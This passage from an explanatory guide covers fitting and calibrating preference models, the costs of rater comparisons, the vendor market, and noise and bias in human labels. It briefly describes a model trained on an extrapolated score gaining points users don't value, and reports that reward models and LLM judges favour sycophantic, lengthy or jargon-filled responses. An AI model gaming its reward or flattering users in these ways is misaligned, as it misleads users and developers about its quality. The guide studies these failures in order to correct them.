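Accuracy is the share of held-out comparisons in which the model gives the chosen response the higher score. Its ceiling is below 100% because users disagree. If 69% of users prefer A to B, no model can predict more than 69% of the choices between them. Useful baselines are the best single grader and an equally weighted sum of the graders' scores. If the fitted model doesn't beat them, either the weights matter little for these responses or there are too few comparisons to estimate them.

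Calibration is a separate test of whether the scores really are in log-odds. The developer sorts held-out comparisons by the predicted probability that the higher-scoring response wins, and checks how often it did. Here is an invented example with 1,000 comparisons:

| Number of comparisons | Average prediction | Observed frequency | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 55% | 54% | 1 point |
| 350 | 70% | 64% | 6 points |
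| 250 | 90% | 80% | 10 points |

The expected calibration error, which is the average gap weighted by the number of comparisons, is 0.05 here. The model is right 64% of the time but predicts 69% on average, so it is overconfident. Multiplying all its scores by about 0.65 would fix most of this. The predicted winners and the trade-off rate would stay the same, because both weights shrink by the same factor, but the prediction for A over B would fall from 69% to 63%. The developer should choose the factor on one part of the held-out data and test it on another.

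A low calibration error isn't enough to show that a preference model is useful. If the responses in each pair are in random order, a model that predicts 50% for every pair would be perfectly calibrated, but it couldn't be used to tell better responses from worse ones.

Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, measured calibration for the reward models on the leaderboard of RewardBench 2, including only those trained with the Bradley-Terry loss. Each question in this benchmark has four candidate responses, one of them correct. The extension of Bradley-Terry to four options is

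P(response i is best) = exp(rᵢ) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂) + exp(r₃) + exp(r₄))

They sorted these probabilities into ten bins and compared them with how often the response was the correct one. Models with low calibration error also tended to have high accuracy, but the correlation was imperfect, so calibration still needs to be checked even for models that rank high on the leaderboard. The link was strongest for safety and for spotting off-topic answers, and weakest for maths and for instructions with precise constraints. Thies and colleagues suggest that a model's confidence is a poorer guide in maths because a small slip can make an answer completely wrong.

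Two details limit what a developer can take from these results. The formula in their appendix divides the raw scores instead of their exponentials. This may be shorthand, but taken literally it wouldn't give valid probabilities for negative scores. The benchmark also counts one response as correct, but users may disagree. A model that rightly predicts a 70:30 split would look underconfident if the benchmark always counted the majority's choice as correct. The developer's own held-out comparisons are therefore a better test of a scale meant to express users' preferences.

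Swapping the order of the responses is another quick check. The regression always passes, because swapping them reverses the sign of every difference. But an LLM judge that reads both responses together can give a different answer when the order changes. If it gives A a 70% chance of being better when A comes first and 55% when A comes second, the developer can average the two log-odds, which gives 63%. A judge whose answer often flips with the order adds little information for its cost.

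### Errors that depend on the source or the topic

A model can be well calibrated on average and still make large errors that cancel out, so the developer should compare predictions with choices separately for each topic, for small and large leads in each grader's score, and for each system that wrote the responses. For example, if users choose the more factual response less often than predicted when its lead is large, a curve would fit factuality better than a single weight. With only 50 comparisons in a group, though, chance can easily produce a gap of 10 percentage points.

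Reward models can make large errors about particular systems. *CHARM* (Zhu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared scores from five reward models with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between anonymous answers from two language models. The scores broadly followed the ratings, but the reward models greatly overrated some systems. For example, some reward models scored a small version of Google's Gemma 2 that had gone through additional preference training above systems that voters clearly preferred.

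The Arena's Elo ratings can reveal such errors because they are Bradley-Terry scores in another unit:

expected win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − own rating) / 400))

A lead of 100 points means a win rate of 64%, and one unit of log-odds is about 174 points. CHARM adds the same offset to all the overrated system's scores, chosen so that the average predicted win rate against a reference system matches the rate from the Arena. It then uses the adjusted scores to relabel the winners and trains the reward model further on the new labels.

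Skywork, the reward model with the largest error, predicted a win rate for the small Gemma against GPT-4o-mini that was at least 32 percentage points away from the Arena's. After the correction, Skywork's accuracy on the benchmark RM-Bench rose from 69.9% to 71.5%, and on its chat questions from 68.7% to 73.9%. Training on the same responses without the offset left overall accuracy almost unchanged at 70.0%, so the improvement came from the correction. Across the five reward models, the average improvement was only 0.74 points, and the model with the smallest initial error became slightly worse. The correction is therefore worth applying only when the check finds a substantial error.

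The error also varied by topic. On the paper's mismatch measure, where 0 means the predicted win rate matches the Arena's, the error was 0.89 for factual questions and 0.32 for maths. Separate offsets for six topics raised Skywork's RM-Bench accuracy to 72.3%, compared with 71.4% for a single offset in the same experiment. However, if the target win rate was the same for every topic, this method would also penalise a system for being truly better at one topic than at others.

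An offset for a whole system is a crude correction because it lowers the scores of that system's good and bad responses alike. Emojis appeared 2.4 times as often in winning responses as in losing ones before the correction, and 0.61 times as often afterwards, so the correction may have turned a bias towards emojis into a bias against them. Arena voters' tastes may also differ from those of the developer's users, so the developer should, where possible, compute the win rates from comparisons made by its own users.

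### Outside the fitted range

The regression is fitted to the responses that users compared. Suppose nearly all of those had clarity scores between 4 and 8. A response with 0.50 for factuality and 10 for clarity would still get 6 × 0.50 + 0.5 × 10 = 8.0 from the formula, slightly more than A's 7.9. No user has seen such a response, and many might reject a very clear text that is wrong half the time. Training on this score would reward a model for moving in that direction, because each extra point of clarity adds 0.5 however high the clarity score already is.

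Curves and networks are no safer, since the data doesn't determine their shape beyond the last observed score. A developer can cap each grader's contribution at the edge of the fitted range, so that raising clarity above 8 adds nothing to the total. A gate on factuality would also prevent this failure. It is better to track how far scores have moved during training and collect new comparisons among the model's current responses. If the total keeps rising while users still choose the new version over the old one only 50% of the time, the model is gaining points that users don't value.

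### Refitting after a change

When a grader changes, the old weights may no longer apply. If a new clarity judge gives every response 2 points less, the predictions stay the same, because the shift cancels when one response's score is subtracted from the other's. But if the new judge spreads its scores half as widely, B's lead in clarity shrinks from 2 points to 1, and under the old weights the predicted share of users who prefer A rises from 69% to 79%.

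The developer can fix this without new choices from users. The users' preferences between A and B are still valid, so the developer only needs to score the stored responses with the new judge and fit the regression again. Rescoring is cheap, as Sunkavalli's essay audit showed, whereas a new comparison takes a person's time. This is a good reason to keep the full text of every response and not just its scores. Adding or removing a grader also requires a new fit, as Faustino points out, and the same procedure works there.

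A change in the model that writes the responses is harder to handle. The stored comparisons may be between responses with obvious factual errors, while the new model's errors are rarer and subtler. Users who noticed the old errors may miss the new ones, so the weight on factuality could change even though the grader and the users are the same. The developer can first check whether the existing weights still predict users' choices in a small batch of comparisons between the new model's responses. If they do, the old data remain useful. If they don't, the developer should refit mainly on new comparisons, with enough pairs on which the graders disagree to estimate the trade-off rate again.

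## What the comparisons take in people, time and money

A developer who only needs weights for a handful of graders can use a few hundred comparisons, or a few thousand if the graders overlap or users want different things on different topics. A preference model that reads the responses directly usually needs tens of thousands, and Meta collected more than a million for Llama 2. At about $15 per comparison, which is realistic for ordinary raters, 800 comparisons cost about $12,000 and 50,000 cost about $765,000.

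### How many comparisons are enough

The number of choices the regression needs depends mainly on how evenly users are split. Suppose a developer asks different users to choose between responses A and B and wants a 95% interval that excludes an even split. This takes about 30 choices if 69% of users prefer A, about 390 if 55% do, and about 2,400 if 52% do. These numbers give only a 50% chance of getting such an interval, and an 80% chance takes about twice as many choices. The closest decisions need the most data but usually matter least, because nearly half the users prefer the other response.

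Overlap between graders raises the number. The comparisons needed to estimate one grader's weight with a given precision grow in proportion to

1 / (1 − R²)

where R² is the share of the variation in that grader's score differences that the other graders can explain. If two LLM judges' score differences have a correlation of 0.9, R² is 0.81 and the developer needs about five times as many comparisons as with unrelated judges. Fitting separate weights for five topics also takes about five times as many, so 800 can easily become 4,000.

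It also matters how many people make the choices. If each person makes m choices, and two choices by the same person have a correlation of ρ, the number of choices has to be divided by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

to get the number of independent choices they are worth. With a ρ of 0.05, 800 choices from 20 people are worth about 270 independent ones, while 800 choices from 200 people are worth about 700. If each person needs half an hour of training at $40 an hour, the larger group adds $3,600 to the bill, which is usually money well spent.

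A reward model has a harder task than the regression because it works from the text of each response instead of a few numbers supplied by graders. It has to learn, for example, what an invented trial result looks like. Published datasets give an idea of the scale. OpenAI collected choices between summaries for *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* (Stiennon and colleagues, 2020) and rankings for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Anthropic's HH-RLHF is the source of the helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons in several experiments described earlier. The chip maker NVIDIA has published the HelpSteer series, which includes the data from *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024).

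| Year | Dataset | Size | Raters and format |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | OpenAI's summaries | About 65,000 pairs | Contractors chose between two summaries |
| 2022 | InstructGPT | About 33,000 prompts | About 40 contractors ranked 4 to 9 responses per prompt |
| 2022 | HH-RLHF | More than 160,000 pairs | Crowdworkers chatted with the model and chose between two replies on an eight-point scale |
| 2023 | Llama 2 | About 1.4 million pairs | Annotators chose between two responses and gave one of four strengths |
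| 2024 | HelpSteer2-Preference | 7,118 pairs after filtering | Three to five annotators per pair gave a direction, a strength and a written reason |
| 2025 | HelpSteer3-Preference | More than 40,000 pairs | Annotators compared responses to general, scientific, coding and multilingual prompts |

More preference data does not always produce a better reward model. On the hard chat questions in RewardBench, where guessing scores 50%, versions of Llama 3 70B trained on HH-RLHF scored no higher than 60%. The same model trained on the ratings in HelpSteer2, which has only 10,000 prompts, scored above 80%. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to noise in the older HH-RLHF labels. Their best reward model, which combined the HelpSteer2 ratings with 6,766 training pairs from HelpSteer2-Preference, ranked first on RewardBench overall in October 2024. A strong starting model has evidently reduced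 the number of comparisons needed for general chat. But RewardBench tests only whether the model picks the better response, and a developer who also wants accurate probabilities on unusual topics should still plan for tens of thousands of comparisons.

The largest companies may use far more or far less than these datasets suggest. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook, Lambert writes that as of 2026 nobody has released an open model together with all its human preference data and a full account of how they collected it. He names the HelpSteer datasets as the largest recent public ones.

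### From a prompt to a usable choice

Collecting comparisons starts with prompts and responses. Lambert recommends taking the responses from the model in training or a close relative, since response patterns differ between model families. For conversations with several turns, raters either judge only the last response or judge the responses at every turn and continue from the one they prefer. The second method requires the developer to keep the model running while raters work.

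The next step is to find raters, usually through a vendor such as Scale AI or Surge AI. In Lambert's experience, vendors are short of workers and favour customers with large budgets or famous names. They often discount the first batches, and their standard terms may forbid publishing anything made with the data. Customers have to book coding and maths raters weeks ahead. Lambert also reports that some vendors delivered what they promised only after the customer threatened legal or financial action.

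Before paying for a full batch, the developer can test candidate raters on a few dozen pairs with a clear answer, such as one correct and one incorrect calculation. This test finds careless raters, but it can't determine whose tastes are right. A developer who removes everyone with unusual tastes will measure only the tastes of those who remain.

The instructions can change the trade-off rate itself. NVIDIA told its annotators to rank responses by four criteria in order of priority:

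1. following the instructions in the prompt
2. correctness
3. formatting
4. clarity

Under NVIDIA's priority list, graders were to favour the higher-ranked criterion when two conflicted. Anyone who followed this strictly would always choose the more factual A over the clearer B, however much users valued clarity. That is a reasonable policy for a general assistant, but a model fitted to such choices learns NVIDIA's rate for trading clarity against factuality instead of the users'. To measure the users' rate, a developer has to leave out the priority list.

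Then each rater reads the prompt and both responses, checks the facts and chooses. Two 400-word responses take about three and a half minutes to read at 230 words a minute, so a five-minute comparison leaves little time for checking. NVIDIA's annotators had to search the internet when they were unsure whether a response was correct. They could also reject both responses. In one example from their guidelines, the prompt asks for the time in Singapore when it is 1 pm in San Francisco. The responses give 8 pm and 10 pm, but the correct answer is 4 or 5 am the next day, depending on the season.

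Finally, someone reviews the labels and removes those that look careless or contradictory. On larger projects, the vendor delivers data in weekly batches so the buyer can correct the instructions. Lambert describes a six-week contract of about $500,000, which is small by the industry's standards. The buyer discards more of the early batches than the later ones, and hopes the data will be visibly improving the model by the fourth or fifth week. A team without a working training pipeline may not learn of a problem in time, and will have to keep collecting comparisons of responses from a model it doesn't trust. Lambert thinks companies have probably spent millions of dollars on preference data that was never used in a final model.

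A project with 800 comparisons can avoid most of this. A developer can hire a few dozen people directly, look at the first 50 choices and rewrite the instructions before collecting the rest.

### What each rater records

The cheapest label records only which option the annotator prefers. Grading the strength of that preference takes a few seconds more, but developers don't always use the extra detail. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) points out that Meta's annotators for Llama 3 chose among four strengths, from "marginally better" to "significantly better". In training, Meta treated the top two strengths as the same and threw away all the comparisons labelled with the other two.

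Developers disagree about whether to allow ties. Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena) lets voters call a tie. NVIDIA didn't, because it wanted annotators to look for small differences. A tie is useful evidence for fitting a trade-off rate. If a user can't decide between A and B, the whole factuality scale is probably worth close to 6.7 points of clarity to that user. A forced choice would record the same indecision as a random pick, which is unbiased but noisier.

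Ranking several responses at once takes less reading than comparing them in separate pairs. A rater who ranks K responses to one prompt produces K(K − 1)/2 pairs. Ranking four responses therefore gives six pairs from reading four texts, while six separate comparisons could mean reading twelve. OpenAI's 33,000 rankings for InstructGPT, each of four to nine responses, contain between about 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs. But the pairs from one ranking are not independent. A ranking of four is roughly equivalent to three choices: the best of four, the best of the remaining three, and the better of the last two. Ranking nine long responses is also tiring, and the middle positions may be close to random.

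The developer must also decide whether to pay three people to judge one pair or one person to judge each of three pairs. For fitting weights, three different pairs are usually better because they cover more combinations of factuality and clarity. But without any repeats, the developer can't tell whether users disagree or the formula is wrong. A sensible compromise is to have several people judge a random tenth of the pairs and one person judge each of the rest.

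Crowdworkers are adequate for questions that any user could answer, such as which of two explanations is easier to follow. A doctor can mark the errors that users would miss once, and ordinary readers can then choose between the marked summaries. This takes much less of doctors' time than having them make the comparisons, and it avoids fitting the model to an expert's taste in clarity.

### Ratings and preferences for the same responses

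HelpSteer2-Preference is the best available evidence on whether to collect ratings or choices, because Wang and colleagues collected both for the same responses. Annotators from Scale AI first rated each of two responses on a five-point scale for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They then chose the better response, marked how strongly they preferred it on a three-level scale, and explained why.

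The choices mostly followed the ratings, with a correlation of 0.90 between the strength of preference and the difference in helpfulness. In 93.4% of the strong preferences, the helpfulness scores differed by three or four points. But when both responses had the same helpfulness score, annotators consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases, so the choices contained distinctions that the five-point scale was too coarse to record. The correlation might have been lower if the ratings and choices had come from different people, since an annotator who has just given one response a 4 and the other a 3 is likely to choose the first.

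Wang and colleagues then trained reward models from Llama 3.1 70B on each kind of label and tested them on RewardBench:

| Labels and training method | Score |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings, predicted directly | 93.0 |
| Choices, ordinary Bradley-Terry loss | 91.5 |
| Choices, with the strength subtracted from the score difference (as in Llama 2) | 91.5 |
| Choices, with the loss multiplied by the strength | 92.7 |
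| Ratings first, then choices with the multiplied loss | 93.7 |

RewardBench has 2,985 questions, so the standard error of each score is about half a point, and the difference between 93.0 and 92.7 could easily be chance. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format matters less than whether training uses everything the annotators recorded. They also found that choices derived from ratings made poor training data for a Bradley-Terry model, so a developer who wants choices should collect them directly. If raters have to read both responses anyway, also having them rate each one adds little to the cost. Ratings also help when the developer needs a pass mark, because a model trained on them usually gives scores from 0 to 4, where 4 means perfectly helpful, while the best model trained on choices gave scores from −33.5 to 2.7.

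The written reasons were less useful in training. A model trained to explain its choice before stating it scored 88.1, while one trained to state only the choice scored 90.0. Reasons can still help a developer find misunderstood instructions, but asking for them on every pair is hard to justify.

For a common scale, the filtering deserves more attention than the benchmark scores. Wang and colleagues kept the three most similar labels for each pair, on a scale from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no 0. They dropped the pair if those labels were more than two points apart (10% of pairs) or if their average rounded to 0 (22%). Together, these rules remove every pair on which the three labels disagree about which response is better. For example, the first rule removes a pair labeled −2, −2 and 1 because the labels span three points, and the second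 removes one labeled −1, −1 and 1 because the average, −0.33, rounds to 0.

Suppose exactly three people judge each pair and 69% of people prefer A to B. All three will agree in about 36% of cases, so the filter discards nearly two thirds of such pairs. By contrast, it discards only 17% of pairs on which 94% of people agree. Most of what it removes are conflicts between qualities, which carry the most information about the trade-off rate. Among the pairs that remain, the log-odds for A are

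log(0.69³ / 0.31³) = 3 × log(0.69 / 0.31) = 2.4

In the filtered data, 92% of people therefore appear to prefer A. Filtering triples every log-odds if the raters judge independently and all have the same probability of choosing A. Both weights in the regression also triple, so the trade-off rate stays the same, but the predicted probabilities are far too close to 0 or 1. Filtering makes sense for training a model to pick winners, but a developer who wants scores in log-odds should fit the model to the individual choices and remove only the clearly careless ones.

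### The case for ordinal labels

Liu and colleagues propose to treat a graded label as an estimate of how many people would prefer A. "Better" becomes 1, "slightly better" becomes 0.75, a tie becomes 0.5, and so on down to 0. If z is this number, the loss is

loss = −z × log P(A preferred to B) − (1 − z) × log P(B preferred to A)

For a bare choice, z is 1 or 0 and this is the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. With "slightly better", the loss is smallest when A's score is higher by log(0.75 / 0.25), or about 1.1 points, so training stops widening the gap there. With a bare choice, training would keep widening the gap unless other comparisons counteracted it.

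The method assumes that the labels are right on average. If 80% of people would prefer A, for example, 60% of raters might answer "better" and 40% might call a tie, which gives an average of 0.8, counting a tie as half. These labels have a variance of 0.06, compared with 0.16 for bare choices, so one such label is worth about 2.7 bare choices. Liu and colleagues proved that finer labels reduce a standard measure of how easily a model can fit random noise. In their experiments, reward models trained on finer labels were more accurate on both familiar and unfamiliar data. Replacing some clear preferences with ties also helped, with the total number of comparisons unchanged.

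This assumption is weak because raters who write "slightly better" usually mean that the difference is small, not that a quarter of people would disagree. If two responses differ only by a spelling mistake, the correct one is slightly better, and nearly everyone will choose it. NVIDIA's guidelines mix the two meanings by reserving the label for differences that are minor or a matter of personal preference. Liu and colleagues suggest telling raters that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer that response, but most people have little idea what share of the population agrees with them. It would be safer to take a sample of pairs labelled "slightly better" and have other people choose the response they prefer in each pair, without rating how much better it is. If they choose the favoured response 85% of the time, the developer can use 0.85 for that label.

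Wang and colleagues instead multiplied the loss by the strength of the preference, which can give the higher score to the option fewer users prefer. Suppose 69% of users slightly prefer A, which counts once, and 31% strongly prefer B, which counts three times. A's share of the weighted data is 0.69 / (0.69 + 0.93), or 43%, so B gets the higher score. Some developers may want strong preferences to count for more, but the scores are then no longer the log-odds of a user's choice.

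### The price of a usable comparison

The main costs fit in one formula:

cost = (minutes / 60) × hourly pay × raters × (1 + overhead) / (1 − share discarded)

Overhead is what the vendor or the developer spends on recruiting, management and review, as a fraction of pay. Suppose a comparison takes 5 minutes at $40 an hour. One judgement costs $3.33, three judgements cost $10, and an overhead of 30% raises this to $13. If the developer discards 15% of the comparisons, each usable one costs $13 / 0.85, or $15.29. These inputs are invented, and the result is sensitive to all of them:

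| Case | Per usable comparison | 800 comparisons | 50,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs as above | $15.29 | $12,235 | $765,000 |
| One rater instead of three | $5.10 | $4,078 | $255,000 |
| Pay of $20 an hour | $7.65 | $6,118 | $382,000 |
| Overhead of 50% | $17.65 | $14,118 | $882,000 |
| 30% discarded | $18.57 | $14,857 | $929,000 |
| Doctors at $150 an hour, 15 minutes each | $172.06 | $137,647 | $8.6 million |

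The compromise suggested earlier, with one rater for most pairs and three for a tenth of them, would cost about $4,900 for 800 pairs. The developer's own time may then be the largest expense. Two weeks of an engineer's time at $100 an hour, to build the interface and write the instructions, would add $8,000.

With the same inputs (three raters per comparison, 5 minutes per rater and 15% discarded), 800 comparisons take 235 hours of work. A dozen people working 20 hours a week could finish them in a week. Collecting 50,000 comparisons would take about 14,700 hours, or about 80 people working 30 hours a week over a six-week contract. Lambert's $500,000 contract would buy about 33,000 comparisons at $15.29 each, but few would arrive in the first weeks, while the buyer and the vendor work out what they want.

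### Published pay

Vendors rarely publish the price of a comparison. Wang and colleagues list what Scale AI considers when it sets pay, such as the project, the skills needed and the local cost of living, but give no rate. Published wages are easier to find. *Feeding the machine*, a 2025 feature in The Verge, reports that Surge AI's platform paid around $30 an hour. Lu (2025) gives many more figures in *How AI Labs Are Hiring People to Train Models*, but collected most of them from surveys and other websites, and writes for a company that sells recruiting software. *Training large language models on my loved ones' data* is a first-hand account by circe, a pseudonymous AI researcher whose father and best friend both signed up to produce training data.

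| Work | Pay per hour | Source |
|---|---|---|
| General annotation, US | $15–25 | Lu |
| Work on Surge AI's platform | About $30 | *Feeding the machine* |
| Comparing responses about code | $50–65 | Lu |
| Writing maths problems and correcting a model's reasoning | $50 advertised, $25 for reviewing | circe |
| Work for people with a PhD | $80 advertised | circe |
| Lawyers, through the vendor Mercor | $110–130 | Lu |
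| General practitioners, through Mercor | $130–170 | Lu |
| Medical fellows, through Surge AI | $250–450 | Lu |

The $40 in the example is therefore generous for general annotation but too low for code, law or medicine.

Advertised rates can also overstate what people earn. circe's friend did maths work for Outlier, a subsidiary of Scale AI, where half of the assigned tasks were reviews paid at half the advertised rate. If both kinds of task take equally long, the advertised $50 an hour becomes an average of $37.50. The friend also had two hours of unpaid onboarding, and earned nothing for a question that the model answered correctly too quickly. This work produced maths training data rather than comparisons, but a buyer of comparisons should ask about the same things. A vendor that doesn't pay for rejected work can quote a lower price because its workers bear the cost. People who risk losing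 their pay also have a reason to give the answer they expect the reviewer to approve, when the developer wants to know which answer they prefer. *Feeding the machine* notes that both Scale and Surge have faced lawsuits in California over unpaid wages and worker classification.

Vendors' margins suggest an overhead of 30% is somewhat low. Mercor pays about two thirds of its revenue to contractors, according to 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”*, a Chinese summary of a financial document obtained by The Information. Customers therefore pay about $1.50 for every dollar of wages, an overhead of 50%, before counting their own staff. Mercor expects its gross margin to rise from 33% in the second quarter of 2026 to 46% in 2027. If wages remain its main direct cost, customers would then pay about $1.85 per dollar of wages.

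### The market for human data

*How Meta's $14 Billion Scale AI Investment Upended the AI Data Industry* (Perrigo, 2025), an article in TIME, reports an estimate that each leading AI company spends around $1 billion a year on human data. The estimate comes from Garrett Lord, the chief executive of Handshake, a vendor that benefits if customers believe the market is large.

Vendors' revenues at least make that order of magnitude plausible. Fortune (2025) reported that Scale AI had revenue of $870 million in 2024 and expected $2 billion in 2025. Surge AI reportedly took in more than $1 billion in 2024. The investment research firm Sacra writes in *Meta stake triggers Scale client exodus* that Google alone had planned to spend about $200 million with Scale in 2025. Mercor's revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than a year earlier, and about 91% of it came from companies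 that build foundation models.

Chinese companies buy from the same vendors. According to the newsletter Roko's Basilisk, Forbes reported on August 5, 2026 that the six largest Chinese AI laboratories spend roughly $500 million a year with American data-labelling companies. Forbes got this second-hand estimate from two entrepreneurs in the business, who based it on what executives at Tencent and ByteDance had told them.

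These totals cover worked solutions, expert-written answers, safety testing and many other things as well as comparisons. If $1 billion a year went only to comparisons at $15.29 each, it would buy 65 million of them, more than 40 times as many as Meta collected for Llama 2. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* also notes that the Forbes estimate covers data labelling broadly and has no separate figure for training environments.

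Some of the spending appears to be moving away from preferences, though there is no public breakdown by type of data, so the size of the shift is unknown. *Feeding the machine* calls data on which responses people prefer "a crude signal". Perrigo describes a shift towards experts who write out each step of a solution, so that models can learn to reason the same way. Vendors also sell training environments, simulated workplaces where a model attempts tasks and gets a score. Mercor bought Deeptune, which designs such environments, in July 2026. In an example from ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier*, an investigation from November 2026, a vendor builds a copy of PowerPoint and hires consultants and designers to write a rubric for good slides. If a rubric covers both attractive slides and accurate figures, it still needs a rate for trading one against the other.

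A vendor can sell the same environment or standard dataset several times. Forbes BiH's *Isti dobavljači rade za OpenAI i Kinu*, a Bosnian account of the Forbes investigation, describes these off-the-shelf datasets as especially profitable for that reason. ChinaTalk reports that American laboratories may pay four or five times more to be the only buyer. Comparisons are harder to resell, because the most useful ones are between a developer's own current responses, judged by people like its own users. A small developer therefore has to pay the full cost of its comparisons, but it doesn't have to outbid a large laboratory for 800 choices by its own users.

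## How preference data goes wrong and how it shows

A set of 800 comparisons contains the raters' slips, habits and disagreements as well as their preferences. Accidental slips mostly compress the fitted scale, and more data partly makes up for them. A taste that raters share but users don't is worse because it changes the trade-off rate, and more data makes the developer more confident in the wrong rate.

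### Random error

Suppose raters click the wrong button in 10% of comparisons. If a share p of them actually prefer a response, the recorded share is 0.1 + 0.8 × p. In the running example, 86% of users choose a response that leads by 0.3 on factuality, and 73% choose one that leads by 2 points on clarity. The misclicks reduce the recorded shares to 79% and 68%, so the regression gives smaller weights.

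| Flipped choices | Factuality weight | Clarity weight | Clarity points per whole factuality scale | Prediction for A over B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 0.5 | 12 | 69% |
| 10% of all choices | 4.35 | 0.39 | 11.2 | 63% |
| 20% on factuality pairs, 5% on clarity pairs | 3.06 | 0.44 | 6.9 | 51% |

Slips that are equally common in every pair shrink both weights by about the same factor, so the trade-off rate barely changes and A still wins. The last row is more worrying because raters probably overlook a false statement more often than a clumsy sentence, and with these error rates A and B look almost equal.

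*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) accounts for this unevenness in training by estimating a separate flip probability for each pair from the content and how the two responses relate. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) also assumes more noise on complex or ambiguous prompts. Its method flags 3.58% of the labels in NVIDIA's HelpSteer as noisy and 47.77% of those in SHP, a larger dataset. Flipping half of SHP's labels at random would leave no information in the dataset, so many of the flagged labels are probably honest choices on which people differ.

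### Agreement rates and the ceiling on accuracy

A low agreement rate is the usual sign of random error. OpenAI measured agreement in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), and the InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a less common measurement, how often people repeat their own choice.

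| Who judged | What they judged | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|
| Two labellers, 2019 | The best of four texts, in two tasks | 38% and 46% |
| Two labellers, 2020 | Pairs of summaries | 72% |
| Two researchers, 2020 | Pairs of summaries | 73% |
| Two labellers who produced InstructGPT's training data | InstructGPT comparisons | 72.6% |
| Two labellers who produced none of it | InstructGPT comparisons | 77.3% |
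| The same person three days later, 2026 | Pairs of responses to that person's own queries | 68% |

Random guessing would give 50% for pairs and 25% for the choice among four texts. The 2020 researchers agreed with each other no more often than their labellers did, so poor work alone doesn't explain the labellers' disagreements.

An agreement rate also shows roughly where the ceiling on a model's accuracy lies. If a share p of raters prefers one response, two raters agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which for A and B is only 57% even if nobody makes a mistake. For a whole dataset with an agreement rate of a, the highest possible accuracy lies between

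a and (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2

InstructGPT's raters agreed 72.6% of the time, which puts the ceiling on a model's accuracy between 73% and 84%. The ceiling is 73% if raters are unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on all the others, and 84% if they split in the same proportion on every pair. A model that scores 80% on such data may therefore have almost no room to improve, and a score of 90% probably means the model was trained on the test set.

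A person who reverses a choice after three days has usually either made a mistake or never cared much, whereas two people may disagree because of taste. If each choice had a 20% chance of being a mistake, people would repeat 68% of their choices (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68), which matches the figure in the table. The 20% is a high estimate, because the study counted a change to "about the same" as a failure to repeat the choice. Participants repeated 73.9% of their strong preferences and 58.6% of their slight ones, but with ten people and 75 comparisons, chance could explain the gap.

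If the developer knows the slip rate e, the regression can allow for it:

P(A chosen) = e + (1 − 2e) / (1 + exp(−A's lead))

Here A's lead is the weighted sum of the score differences. Christiano and colleagues assumed that 10% of answers were random, which is the same correction with e = 0.05. This correction recovers the right weights only if slips are equally common on all kinds of pairs.

### Errors that raters share

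Suppose the raters make no slips but are too fond of clear writing. Users value a point of clarity at 0.5, and the raters value it at 0.9. The log-odds of preferring A are 6 × 0.3 − 0.9 × 2 = 0, so the raters choose A and B equally often. In the fitted model, the whole factuality scale is worth 6.7 points of clarity, but users value it at 12. With a hundred times as many comparisons, the developer would get a much narrower interval around 6.7. The usual checks would pass, because the held-out choices come from the same raters.

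Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, found an error of this kind caused by tone. They instructed language models to answer either authoritatively or cautiously, had crowdworkers mark the errors, and marked a sample themselves to check the crowdworkers' marks against. The crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and missed more when the response sounded confident. Confident responses also got higher ratings for overall quality (a correlation of 0.68). The researchers admit that their own marks aren't strictly unbiased.

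These crowdworkers were paying attention. In a related experiment, the researchers sometimes paired a response with one written for a different prompt, and annotators rated the mismatched response lower over 97% of the time. They also marked it as less factual, although its facts were no worse. An attention check like this can detect annotators who aren't reading, but not a bias that attentive annotators share.

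To find a shared bias, the developer needs evidence from outside the group of raters. About 60 real users choosing between A and B would usually be enough to show that the split is not 50:50. The developer can also have an expert mark the factual errors in a sample of responses, then check how often raters chose the response with the worse error.

### Counterfactual pairs

A third test changes one feature of a response and leaves the rest alone. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025; ICLR 2026) used it to test preference models for five biases: length, structure (mostly lists), jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness.

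They had GPT-4o rewrite a response to add the feature, then rewrite the result to remove it. Comparing the two rewrites is fairer than comparing a rewrite with the original, because both rewrites reflect GPT-4o's style. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 such pairs. The researchers then gave the pairs to four reward models and three LLM judges.

Human majorities preferred the longer version in 33.7% of pairs, while the reward models preferred it in 60.1%. For jargon, the figures were 20.9% and 47.5%. LLM judges chose the sycophantic version in about 75 to 85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for people. Across all the features, the models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. (The paper calls this miscalibration, but it is a disagreement rate and not a test of predicted probabilities.)

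Part of the cause seems to be in the reward models' training data. When only one of two responses was structured as a list, it won 65.5% of the time, and responses with jargon won 54.4% of the time. The models apparently turned these small imbalances into strong preferences. On the counterfactual pairs, the features' average correlation was +0.36 with the models' choices and −0.12 with people's.

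To correct the reward model, Bharadwaj and colleagues took comparisons in which neither response had the feature, used GPT-4o to add it to the rejected response, and trained the model on these new pairs to keep preferring the other response. They used 500 to 1,000 of these pairs per feature, sometimes with a few hundred ordinary comparisons. The model's average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and its scores on RewardBench hardly changed. But the effect varied a lot between features.

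| Feature | Change in disagreement with people, in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
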